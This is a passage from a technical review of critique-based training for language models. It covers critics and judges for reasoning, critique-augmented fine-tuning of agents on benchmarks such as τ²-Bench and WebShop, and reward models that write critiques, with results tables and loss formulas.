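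A developer can also train the solver to respond better to criticism, instead of training the critic. *ReCrit* (2026) bases its training on how an answer changes after feedback. It raised Qwen3.5-4B's average score after feedback from 38.2 to 51.5 on three science tests, compared with 41.7 for Critique-GRPO.

### Does learning to judge improve solving?

In all these experiments, the solver received help from a critic. CFT suggested that training on critiques might also make a model better at solving problems on its own. Four studies have tested whether using reinforcement learning to train a model to judge has the same effect.

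*JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B first as a judge and then as a solver. In the judging stage, the model read a solution, wrote a critique, and earned a reward if its verdict was correct. It saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem. After 145 steps of judging, it trained for 105 steps with ordinary RLVR. The main control trained with ordinary RLVR for all 250 steps.

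In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, on 40,000 examples, each with an image, a question and two responses. They rewarded the model for choosing the response that people or GPT had preferred. They removed GPT's explanations so that the model had to generate its own reasoning. A tenth of the reward was for putting the reasoning and the final choice in the required format.

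Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers and critiques together. Ordinary reinforcement learning samples several answers to a question. Yang and colleagues also sample several critiques of an answer, which they call second-order rollout. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a critique with a correct verdict earns 0.7. The method uses the same questions as ordinary training, so it needs no extra data, but it needs more computation.

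In the fourth study, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for judging their own answers. The table also includes their results for combined training. All scores measure how well models solve problems without a critic, and each row is an average over a different set of tests.

| Model | Before | Judging only | Solving only | Judging, then solving | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.0 | 75.9 | 76.1 | 79.8 | 79.7 |
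| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.4 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | 38.4 | 38.9 | 38.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 48.3 | 56.7 | – | 59.3 |

(The Qwen2.5-VL-7B averages leave out tests of judging and of operating a computer, and the starting average is recalculated from the individual scores. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a period of solving alone followed the mixed training.)

Training only on judging answers improved all three models whose starting scores are known. For two of them, it nearly matched training on solving, which had added only two or three points. The third gained 15 points from solving and less than half as much from judging. Yang and colleagues found an even larger difference with smaller versions of Qwen2.5. Their 3B model gained 8.4 points from judging and 27.1 from solving.

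Chen and colleagues don't give starting scores in their main comparison, but a separate test suggests that their models also had little to gain from practice at solving problems. They scored the most common of 32 answers to each MATH-500 problem. A 1.5B model got 52.2 before training, 54.2 after training to solve, and 55.2 after training to judge. The two kinds of training may look equally good mainly when neither helps much.

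Yang and colleagues' starting score may also be artificially low. They first fine-tuned the model on 1,339 critiques by GPT-5 to teach it the format. It scored 77.9 on GSM8K after this step, while Wang, Yue and Chen had measured 85.4 for the untrained model. Different prompts could explain the gap, but so could format drift from the fine-tuning, in which case part of the gain from judging would be recovery from that drift.

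### What does the model learn from judging?

A model trained to judge also gets practice at reasoning before it answers. To test whether this practice alone could explain the improvement in solving, Wang and colleagues trained a copy of their model with a reward only for following the reasoning format. Its average score on the solving tests rose from 53.4 to 54.0, compared with 56.4 after training on preferences. The format therefore accounts for about a fifth of the overall gain, though nearly half of the gain on image reasoning.

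They attribute the rest of the gain to better perception, because choosing between two descriptions of an image requires looking at it closely. This is plausible, but the gain could also come from practising on 40,000 more images. A useful control would be to train the model to answer the same questions instead of comparing candidate answers.

The model's results depended on how it learned to judge. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on GPT's written judgements of the 40,000 pairs, its overall average, including the judging tests, was 53.6, compared with 57.4 after reinforcement learning on the pairs. Imitating judgements therefore didn't help here, unlike in CFT's mathematics results.

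The headline gain of 5.7% in the LLaVA-Critic-R1 paper is a relative one. On the printed averages, it amounts to 3.1 points.

Learning to judge answers may also help a model notice its own mistakes while it works. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert errors into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked their models to continue the solutions. The model trained to judge reached the correct answer much more often than the one trained to solve, which did little better than the untrained model. This is more direct evidence of noticing mistakes than a higher test score, because the model could succeed only by recovering from the error.

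Duo and colleagues think that judging teaches a model to drop bad ideas early. After training on judging and then on solving, their model's responses on mathematics tests averaged 14,800 tokens, 37% fewer than the 23,400 after ordinary RLVR. (They report 42%, which is the average of the reductions on each test.) Words such as "but" and "wait" also became rarer. After training on judging alone, responses still averaged 22,400 tokens, and they became much shorter only after the model had practised solving again.

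### Is it better to judge first?

The best evidence for learning to judge first is the 3.7-point gain over ordinary RLVR in Duo and colleagues' experiment. Half of that gain comes from one competition test with 30 problems, although they averaged ten runs. The two models' training also differed in a way besides judging, because half of the solutions the judge read came from another reasoning model, MiMo-7B-RL, while the ordinary RLVR model saw only its own attempts.

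The other studies don't confirm the benefit. Wang and colleagues' model scored 0.2 points lower with judging first than with solving alone. Chen and colleagues' 7B model lost 0.2 points, while their 3B and 1.5B models gained 0.6 and 1.4. A larger model may benefit more, but the training data and schedules also differed.

The order didn't matter much for mathematics in Duo and colleagues' experiment, where mixing judging and solving scored 79.7. It mattered more on five tests in other subjects, including programming, science and instruction following. There, judging first averaged 78.1, mixed training 75.0 and ordinary RLVR 73.7. Judging alone reached 77.8, so the model needed hardly any solving practice to get that improvement.

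Alternating between the two tasks looks more dependable. When Chen and colleagues alternated periods of solving and judging, all three models beat the versions trained only to solve, by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points in order of size. Yang and colleagues' joint training led by 2.2 to 2.8 points on three sizes of Qwen2.5. Nearly half of the 7B model's lead came from OlympiadBench, where it scored 39.8 against 33.7, a difference of about 41 problems. That difference is too large to be explained by a few lucky answers, but the joint method also used extra computation, and longer ordinary training might have closed some of the gap.

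### Does learning to solve improve judging?

Learning to solve problems helps a model judge answers much less reliably than the reverse. Wang and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to solve problems, using a set of 70,000, lowered its average on two judging tests from 61.3 to 57.2. Training it to judge afterwards raised that average to 64.9 and slightly improved its solving, from 56.7 to 57.5. Learning to solve first was therefore better for this model.

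*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) suggests that whether better solvers are also better judges depends on what the judge sees. Across models trained for different kinds of task, the correlation between solving and judging ability was 0.63 when the judge saw only a final answer and −0.53 when it saw the full reasoning. But the tasks differed as well as the models, so these correlations can't show that practice at solving made any model a worse judge.

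A model can also become more lenient without becoming more accurate. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) trained very small models to multiply numbers and check their own steps. Reinforcement learning made them reject fewer correct steps but approve more wrong ones. The paper's explanation is that rejecting a correct step wastes some of a limited number of attempts, so the reward favours leniency.

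In Yang and colleagues' experiment, adding practice at solving to critique training improved judging. The model trained on both tasks gave the correct verdict 78.6% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the model trained only on critiques. The smaller models improved by about two points. Solving practice alone can make a model worse at judging, so a developer who wants a good judge may do best to keep judging in the training mix.

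## Do critiques help train agents that act over many steps?

In the most direct test so far, agents that learned to explain their own mistakes did better than agents that learned only the corrected steps. This held for all four models and both environments. The gain was usually a few points, and it relied on an expert that could see the right answers.

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, such as searching a shop, calling a tool or asking a customer a question. It reads the result of each step before choosing the next. One wrong step can spoil everything after it, and a score at the end doesn't show which step went wrong.

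A corrected step may not show what was wrong with the original. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking, and the agent cancels it at once. In the corrected step, the agent asks the customer to confirm first. The correction alone doesn't show whether the agent broke a rule, used the wrong tool or acted before it had enough information. A critique can give the rule that the agent must get confirmation before any cancellation or paid change. The agent could then apply that rule when another customer asks for a paid flight change.

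### Training on the agent's own mistakes

In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Thomas Zeng and colleagues introduced critique-augmented agentic fine-tuning (CAFT). The student model attempts each training task 16 times. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, then marks every step right or wrong. For each wrong step, the expert writes a one-sentence critique in the first person, as if the student were reflecting, and the exact step the student should have taken.

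In both environments, the expert has information that the student never sees. In τ²-Bench, where the agent serves airline and retail customers under a written policy, the expert sees the correct actions, the scoring criteria and the simulated customer's hidden instructions. In WebShop, where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a request, the expert sees which product that is.

Write $h$ for the history before a step, $a$ for the student's step, $f$ for a fixed message saying that the step was a mistake, $c$ for the critique and $\tilde a$ for the corrected step. The loss for one step is

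$$L = \begin{cases} -0.1\,\log p_\theta(a \mid h) & \text{if the step was right,} \\ -\log p_\theta(c, \tilde a \mid h, a, f) & \text{if it was wrong.} \end{cases}$$

Training examples for wrong steps use the critique-then-correction format, with the mistake left in the input. After training, nobody flags the agent's mistakes.

Training on correct steps seems to protect the agent's ordinary behaviour. When Zeng and colleagues left these steps out, one student, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, scored 53.2 on τ²-Bench instead of 60.3. Raising their weight from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the score almost as much, to 54.7, probably because the student then spent most of its training copying itself.

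### Critiques compared with corrections

Zeng and colleagues trained each student on four versions of the data. All four had the same attempts and expert notes, and differed only in the treatment of wrong steps. Each score is the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Environment and student | Before | Critique and correction | Critique only | Correction, mistake kept | Correction, mistake removed |
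|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 46.6 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 49.3 | 49.7 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| τ²-Bench, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 | 52.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 55.9 | 54.6 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 59.2 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 61.0 | 60.4 | 57.9 | 59.6 |
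| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 58.9 | 54.8 | 37.1 | 31.6 |

The full method scored an average of 8.4 points higher than ordinary training on corrections, which removes the mistake from the input. Keeping the mistake explains little of this gap, since it raised the score of correction-only training by 1.3 points. When both versions kept the mistake, training on critiques alone beat training on corrections alone in all eight settings, by an average of 5.0 points.

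Nemotron on WebShop accounts for more than 40% of both totals. Without it, the full method's average lead is 5.6 points and the critique-only lead is 3.1.

The τ²-Bench results come from 60 test tasks and the WebShop results from 100, so a two-point gap in one setting is weak evidence, even with 16 attempts at each task. All eight gaps go in the same direction, which is stronger evidence, but they aren't eight independent tests because the students share the same test tasks.

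The comparison is cleaner than most of those for critique fine-tuning (CFT) in mathematics, where the critiques and answers often came from different sources, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. On WebShop, the students normally reason before each action, but the expert's corrections are bare actions, such as a click on the next page of results. Training on them may teach a student to skip its reasoning, while a critique preserves some of it. The corrections are also short, so the right steps make up a larger share of the training in the correction-only version. Zeng and colleagues tuned the weight of 0.1 for the full method, and another weight might suit corrections better.

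### What the expert needs to know

The critiques were much less useful when the expert had no privileged information. Without it, the full method's τ²-Bench scores were an average of 7.5 points lower across the three smaller students, dropping from 46.6 to 34.2 for the weakest and from 60.3 to 57.7 for Nemotron. All three still did better than before training, but the two small Gemma students would have done better with plain corrections from an expert that had the information.

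Detailed instructions on what counts as a mistake mattered less. With privileged information but only a minimal prompt, the weakest student lost 6.5 points, the next weakest lost 2.1, and Nemotron lost nothing.

Gemma 4 31B also served as its own expert. It gained 4.3 points on τ²-Bench and 7.9 on WebShop, so a developer may not need a stronger model. But most of the WebShop gain came from the corrections, and the critiques added only 1.4 points. The model could also see the right answers when it wrote the critiques.

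### Copying the expert, and training again

A developer with a strong expert could skip the critiques and train the student to copy the expert's successful attempts. On τ²-Bench, copying scored 3.8 and 1.7 points higher than CAFT for the two small Gemma students, but 7.0 points lower for Nemotron. An equal mix of both kinds of data worked best for the Gemma students and raised Gemma 4 E4B to 60.1.

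All three students trained to copy the expert on WebShop fell below 20%, because they kept searching until they ran out of turns and never bought anything. Imitation has worked on WebShop elsewhere, so this looks like a fault in this training run or its data. τ²-Bench, where the results were close, is a better test of CAFT.

A second round, with new attempts and new critiques, raised every student's WebShop score, by an average of 5.3 points. On τ²-Bench, it raised the two small Gemma students' scores slightly but lowered Nemotron's by 1.5 points and Gemma 4 31B's by 4.0.

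Zeng and colleagues also tested whether CAFT is a good starting point for reinforcement learning. They trained Nemotron on τ²-Bench with GRPO, starting separately from the original model, a copy trained on the expert's attempts, and a copy trained with CAFT. The CAFT version finished about five points ahead of the other two on new tasks, and matched the original model's best score after about 60 of the 300 training steps. The version trained on the expert's attempts earned higher rewards in training than the original model but did no better on new tasks. These results are promising, but they come from one model in one environment, where CAFT already had a clear lead before reinforcement learning began.

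When the expert replaced every flagged step during the WebShop test, it intervened 3.1 times per attempt with the CAFT students and 5.3 times with the original students. But the success rate with this help was lower for the CAFT students, at 72% compared with about 80%. They had learned to avoid many of the mistakes that the expert recognised, but the expert was less able to help them recover from the rest.

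### Writing out why one step is better

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also have the agent write critiques, but they start from an expert's successful attempt. At each of the expert's steps, the agent proposes an alternative. The researchers carry out both steps, and the agent's own model compares the results and explains why the expert's choice was better. If the task is to buy a shirt on a $20 budget, for instance, the model may explain that a red shirt at $30 is over budget while a blue one at $15 fits.

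Training then raises $\log p_\theta(c, a^* \mid h)$, where $h$ is the history, $c$ is the explanation and $a^*$ is the expert's step. The input doesn't include the alternative step, so the agent practises reasoning from the history and then acting, as it will in use. The method needs demonstrations, but it doesn't need a reward or a stronger model to write the critiques.

Across eight environments and three models, training models to write these explanations beat plain imitation every time, by an average of 6.5 points. The gains were largest in travel planning (12.8 to 15.0 points), where the agent has to keep track of many constraints, and smallest in answering questions by search (0.6 to 2.1 points).

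In another version from the same study, the agent trained without critiques. It learned to predict what would happen after each step, such as the error message after an invalid date, and then imitated the expert. It gained 5.0 points on average. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing the consequences of other steps, with or without an explanation of which was better.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on explanations of the expert's steps. When these were written without reference to any alternative step or its result, the model's WebShop score fell to 25.0, from 47.3 under plain imitation. Explanations based on real alternatives raised the score to 58.2. This makes it less likely that CAFT works merely by giving the student some reasoning to write, although the two studies used different models and data.

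### Rewarding the right choice

*Agentic Critical Training* (ACT; Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent an expert's step and one of the agent's own, in random order. The agent reasons about which is better, wording the critique however it chooses, and earns a reward for picking the expert's step. After this warm-up, the agent learns to imitate the expert and can then be trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. In use, it acts without comparing two options.

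The method assumes that the expert's step is better than the alternatives. This is usually reasonable when the agent is untrained, but some alternatives may be just as good, and the agent is then penalized for a sound judgement.

Liu and colleagues tested several ways of using the same pairs of steps. The scores below are averages over WebShop, ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments), and familiar and unfamiliar tasks in ALFWorld (household chores described in text).

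| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average |
|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 63.8 |
| The same, with a second stage of reinforcement learning | 58.3 |
| First, supervised training on the better step | 63.8 |
| First, preference learning on the pairs | 64.6 |
| First, a reward for the right choice, without reasoning | 63.4 |
| First, a reward for the right choice, with reasoning (ACT) | 66.3 |

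ACT scored 2.5 points higher than the usual training. Supervised training on the better step in each pair added nothing, and rewarding the agent didn't help when it had to choose without reasoning. The gain seems to need both the reward and the reasoning, though ACT's lead over preference learning was small, at 1.7 points. Longer ordinary training can't explain the gain, because a second stage of reinforcement learning made the agent worse.

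On both models that Liu and colleagues tried, ACT also did better than Zhang and colleagues' method of training on written explanations. But their version of Zhang and colleagues' method scored 42.6 on familiar household tasks with the second model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which was 20 points below plain imitation. In the original study, the explanations had helped on household tasks with all three models. Liu and colleagues may have set up the method badly for Olmo, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether rewards are better than written targets.

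### Agents that read critiques

A critic can also check each step before the agent carries it out. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate critic to write a verdict and its reasons, using labels from a team of larger models. Those models, which may see the correct actions, check for invented information, broken rules and the wrong tool. The agent reads the critic's objections and revises its step. It then trains on the attempts that succeeded, with the critiques in its history.

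Off-the-shelf critics made the agent perform worse. The agent in the table below is an untrained Qwen3-32B, and the last column gives the share of tasks it completed in all four attempts.

| Critic | One attempt | All four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8 | 6.0 |
| Trained critic, 4B | 31.8 | 15.9 |
| Trained critic, 8B | 30.4 | 19.5 |

As a critic, GPT-4.1 rejected about two thirds of the correct steps, which led the agent to make needless revisions. The trained critics rejected fewer than one in five. The trained critics made the agent more consistent but didn't raise its average success rate, so the agent appears to have succeeded on fewer tasks, but more reliably on those.

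The evidence that reading critiques trains a better agent is weaker. Saeidi and colleagues compared critique-trained agents with agents trained on successful attempts without critiques, in four customer service domains. On a single attempt, the critique-trained agents did about as well when they worked alone, averaging 26.3% against 25.6% for a 4B model and 26.9% against 27.1% for an 8B model. With the critic still present, they averaged 28.5% and 30.4%. On the stricter four-attempt measure, the 4B agent did best without its critic and the 8B agent did best with it. Two of the domains have only 18 and 20 tasks, which may explain some of this inconsistency.

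*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (NLAC; Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent with a critic that writes text, then removes the critic after training. In an ordinary actor-critic method, one model acts while another, the critic, estimates as a number how well each action will turn out. NLAC's critic instead predicts in words what will happen after a step and explains whether the step was a good idea. The agent uses this critique to revise the step, and training raises $\log p_\theta(a' \mid h)$, where $a'$ is the revised step and $h$ is the training input. As in the earlier method of imitation learning from language feedback, this input doesn't include the critique.

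The critic learns from single steps. It predicts what will happen from the current position, then compares that prediction with a second one made after the next step. The agent therefore doesn't need to finish a new attempt for every update, and old attempts remain usable.

On 500 new retail tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 42% of the time after NLAC and 32% after GRPO. With the larger QwQ-32B, NLAC's lead over the best ordinary reinforcement learning method shrank to four points. NLAC had no advantage in mathematics, which Hong and colleagues treated as a one-step task, so the critic had no later steps to predict.

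Another of their comparisons shows that the text is useful for more than ranking. When they used the critiques only to pick the best of several proposed steps, the smaller agent's retail score was 29%. The agent improved more when it read a critique and changed its step. A critic trained to output a number predicted success better, but the agent can't learn from a number what to change.

### Critics rewarded for helping an agent

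The last two methods reward the critic when the agent does better. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, train the critic alongside the agent in a method they call ECHO. The agent attempts a task, the critic writes eight critiques of the attempt, and the agent tries again after reading each one. The new scores train the agent, while the critic's reward is

$$r = \ln\frac{1.1 - s_0}{1.1 - s_1},$$

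where $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the scores before and after the critique, from 0 to 1. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29 and one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.05, so the critic has a reason to look for small faults in good attempts.

With Qwen3-4B, ECHO averaged 77.9 across four environments, compared with 70.6 for GRPO. When Li and colleagues froze the critic, the average fell to 69.5, slightly below GRPO. They conclude that a critic becomes outdated because an agent makes different mistakes as it learns. They did find that the common causes of failure changed during training, but they seem to have frozen the critic from the start. If so, the result may only show that an untrained critic gives poor advice. Freezing a critic halfway through training would test the claim better.

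*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) trains only the critic. At one point partway through a task, the critic writes 16 pieces of advice, and the agent, whose weights stay fixed, continues the task once with each. A piece of advice earns a reward if the agent then succeeds. After training, the agent can ask for advice up to three times, whenever it chooses.

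On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, advice from the trained critic raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 21.6% to 46.9%. Advice from an untrained copy of the critic raised it to only 23.3%. Polezhaev and colleagues also trained the agent itself until it stopped improving, which worked about as well, at 49.7%. Adding a critic trained for that improved agent raised the rate to 63.6%, a gain that further training of the agent had not produced.

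Answer leakage is a risk here too. Polezhaev and colleagues accept that on a one-step task, such as a mathematics problem, the critic's best strategy would be to give the agent a full solution. They recommend the method for tasks where the agent still has to gather information. Even on MuSiQue, the critic can read the passages the agent has found and may sometimes state the answer.

The critic's advice also helped in customer service, where there is no such answer to pass on. A critic trained on questions about Wikipedia, with no further training, raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B, an agent much larger than the critic, from 50.3% to 58.1% on 40 retail tasks and from 74.4% to 78.1% on 20 airline tasks.

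## How does critique training relate to preference learning?

Most researchers combine preference labels with critiques, and adding critiques usually makes reward models a few points more accurate. Direct comparisons of the two are rare, and none shows which is better for training a model to solve problems.

### One bit or a paragraph

A preference label on a pair of responses has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, argue that this leaves out why one response is better and how to improve the other. For the jacket question, the label would mark the €66 answer as better than the €68 answer. The label would be the same if the second answer had the right price but was rude to the customer.

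A critique carries more information than a preference label, but it can be wrong, as about a fifth of GPT-4o's critiques were in the first CFT study. It is also harder to turn into a loss. Lee and colleagues point out that free-form feedback doesn't define a differentiable objective, meaning one that training can improve by adjusting the model's parameters. They therefore leave the parameters unchanged and have a language model use the feedback to rewrite a prompt, a program or a molecule. CFT does have a differentiable loss, but it measures how well the model predicts critiques, not how well it answers questions.

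### The two losses on one example

Most preference learning starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score $r$. The probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, the probability is $\sigma(1.5)$, or 0.82. Developers train a reward model by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability over many labelled pairs.

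Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes it as the most widely adopted method of preference-based training, because it is simple and efficient. The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

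where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before training, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor.

The table shows this loss for the jacket question, with invented probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$. It also shows the CFT loss for a separate model that trains on a 25-token critique of the €68 answer. Each token of the critique has a probability of 0.5 before training and 0.8 after.

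| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO: log-probability of the €66 answer | −12 | −10 |
| DPO: log-probability of the €68 answer | −10 | −15 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| CFT loss, summed over the critique | 17.3 | 5.6 |

If DPO raises the log-probability of the right answer by 2 and lowers that of the wrong answer by 5, the difference between them grows by 7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is then $-\log \sigma(0.7)$, or 0.40. The starting loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, which equals one bit. CFT's starting loss is 25 times as large, but part of it comes from the critique's wording, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more CFT teaches.

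The two losses also apply to different text. DPO makes the whole €68 answer less likely, including its correct statement that the shop takes 25% off. CFT trains the model to write a critique that identifies the mistake, but does not directly make either answer more or less likely.

DPO doesn't guarantee that the right answer becomes more likely, because its loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the right and wrong answers' log-probabilities. If the right answer's log-probability fell by 1 and the wrong answer's fell by 8 instead, the loss would still be 0.40. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO can also exploit response length and that flipped labels can distort what the model learns.

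### Adding the reason to the loss

The simplest combination keeps the preference loss and adds a loss on the written reason. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, asked a language model to explain why the preferred response in each pair was better. They then trained on

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y_w \succ y_l),$$

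where $c$ is the explanation and $\gamma$ is its weight. The second term is close to CFT's loss, except that the critique compares two responses.

When trained on reasons as well as preferences, the model needed as little as a third of the preference data to match ordinary DPO. With the same amount of data, its win rate against the original fine-tuned model rose by 8 to 9%. Models with eight billion parameters or fewer were good enough to write the reasons. The experiment shows that reasons can improve preference training, but not that they could replace preferences.

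A similar addition works in reinforcement learning, where the usual signal is also a single number for each attempt. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both to earn rewards and to predict critiques of its attempts. After training on one set of competition problems, it scored 56.7 on MATH-500, compared with 52.6 for ordinary GRPO. After training on another set, it scored 63.6, compared with 55.8. On a creative writing test scored out of 10, it averaged 8.4, compared with 6.8. The critiques came from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, so part of the gain may come from distillation.

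### Reward models that write a critique first

A standard reward model reads a question and a response and outputs a score, without writing anything. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) had the model write a critique first, then score the response with the critique as added input. They call this method CLoud.

The reward model first undergoes supervised fine-tuning on critiques written by a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. It then writes its own critiques of the same responses, and these replace the larger model's. Finally, it trains with the Bradley–Terry loss to score responses and with a critique loss that preserves its ability to write critiques.

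The main test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs in which the reward model should score the better response higher. CLoud raised accuracy by 4.65 points for an 8B model and 5.84 for a 70B model. The benefit was smaller when Ankner and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of 16 responses. In that test, CLoud raised the win rate against another model by 1.84 points for the 8B version and 0.89 for the 70B version.

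Replacing the larger model's critiques was essential. When the scoring step used them, the best-of-16 win rates fell by 3.31 and 1.56 points, to below those of the standard reward models. A reward model scores responses using its own critiques, so it needs to learn from critiques of the same quality.

CLoud is trained partly on text from a much stronger model, while the standard reward model is trained only on labels. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*. Their method, Critic-RM, starts from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and has two stages.

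In the first stage, the model writes ten critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. A pair of responses stays in the training set only if the preferred response has the higher average score. The model then ranks the critiques and keeps the best two, or writes summaries of them. The preference labels serve much the same purpose here as known answers do in self-critique fine-tuning.

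In the second stage, the model trains on a weighted sum of the two losses,

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{critique}} + (1 - \lambda) L_{\text{preference}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first pass through the data, then falls to 0.1 during the second. Reward models tend to overfit when trained repeatedly on the same pairs, whereas critique writing benefits from more training. Reversing the order or keeping the weight constant gave worse results.

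All the reward models in the next table started from the same model and used the same preference pairs.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.3 | 74.5 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| CLoud | 98.0 | 75.6 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 98.0 | 77.0 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 89.6 |
| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 97.5 | 79.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 90.5 |

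The paper's headline gain of 3.7 to 7.3% mixes two comparisons. Critic-RM beat the standard reward model by 3.7 to 4.7% in relative terms, or 3.2 to 4.1 points. The higher figures come from a comparison with Llama-3.1-405B, which judged the responses without special training. Safety questions account for more than half of the gain over the standard reward model.

CLoud's lead over a standard reward model is only 1.2 points here, compared with 5.84 in the original CLoud study. That study started from base models, and its standard 70B reward model scored roughly 77. Critiques may help less when the reward model is already good.

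Poor critiques can make a reward model worse. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) added other models' critiques to the input of a reward model built on LLaMA-7B. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 54.5% to 75.0% with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo, but fell to 43.1% with critiques by LLaMA2-7B-Chat.

### Right preferences for the wrong reasons

A reward model that writes critiques can also learn by reinforcement, with a reward for choosing the response people preferred. As with rewards for verdicts, a bad critique can earn the reward by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens.

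In one example, a model compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It correctly prefers the first, but says that both are factually correct and that the first is better organised. The human critic preferred the first because the second contained historical errors.

One study compared models' critiques with human critiques from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, and counted a model's critique as flawed if its main arguments didn't match those in the human critique. Among correct preferences, 26% had flawed critiques for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a 7B reward model. In mathematics, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare.

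These shares may overstate the problem, because a critique can differ from the human one and still give a good reason, especially on questions of taste. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did the matching, including for its own critiques. Its matching agreed with the researchers' labels on 92% of 49 examples.

Human critiques made this checking much easier. Without them, Gemini's accuracy at judging the critiques fell to 73%, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 86% to 49%.

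Wang and colleagues therefore give a reward of 1 for a correct preference and a bonus if the critique also matches a human critique. An incorrect preference gets no reward, however good the critique. They train another model to predict the bonus for pairs that have only a preference label, because few datasets include human critiques. They keep updating this model during training, because its predictions become less accurate as the reward model's critiques change.

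The bonus appears to have raised a 7B model's average accuracy on seven tests by 1.9 points, from 61.6 to 63.4. The printed average is 64.8, which does not match the seven scores. The critiques became more varied and more critical, with words such as "incorrect" appearing more often and "comprehensive" less often.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, found no clear benefit from the bonus when they tested it on other models. Their own method turns each human critique into a checklist of points that a good critique should make. If a critique gets $m$ points right, leaves out $u$ and misstates $e$, its score is

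$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

The score is 6/9, or 0.67, when three points are right, one is missing and one is misstated. A separate model learns to write checklists for pairs that have no human critiques. If every sampled judgement of a pair is wrong, the checklist also guides a second attempt, much as critiques do in Critique-GRPO.

The table gives average accuracy on seven tests of choosing the better response.

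| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| SFT on human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| DPO | 65.8 | 66.9 |
| GRPO, reward for the right preference | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| The same, with Wang and colleagues' bonus | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH scored about three points higher than GRPO on both models. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for matching the checklist, Gemma's average fell by about two points, and the share of its correct preferences that came with unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%. However, a strong model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote EnGRICH's first checklists from the human critiques, and ordinary GRPO had no such help.

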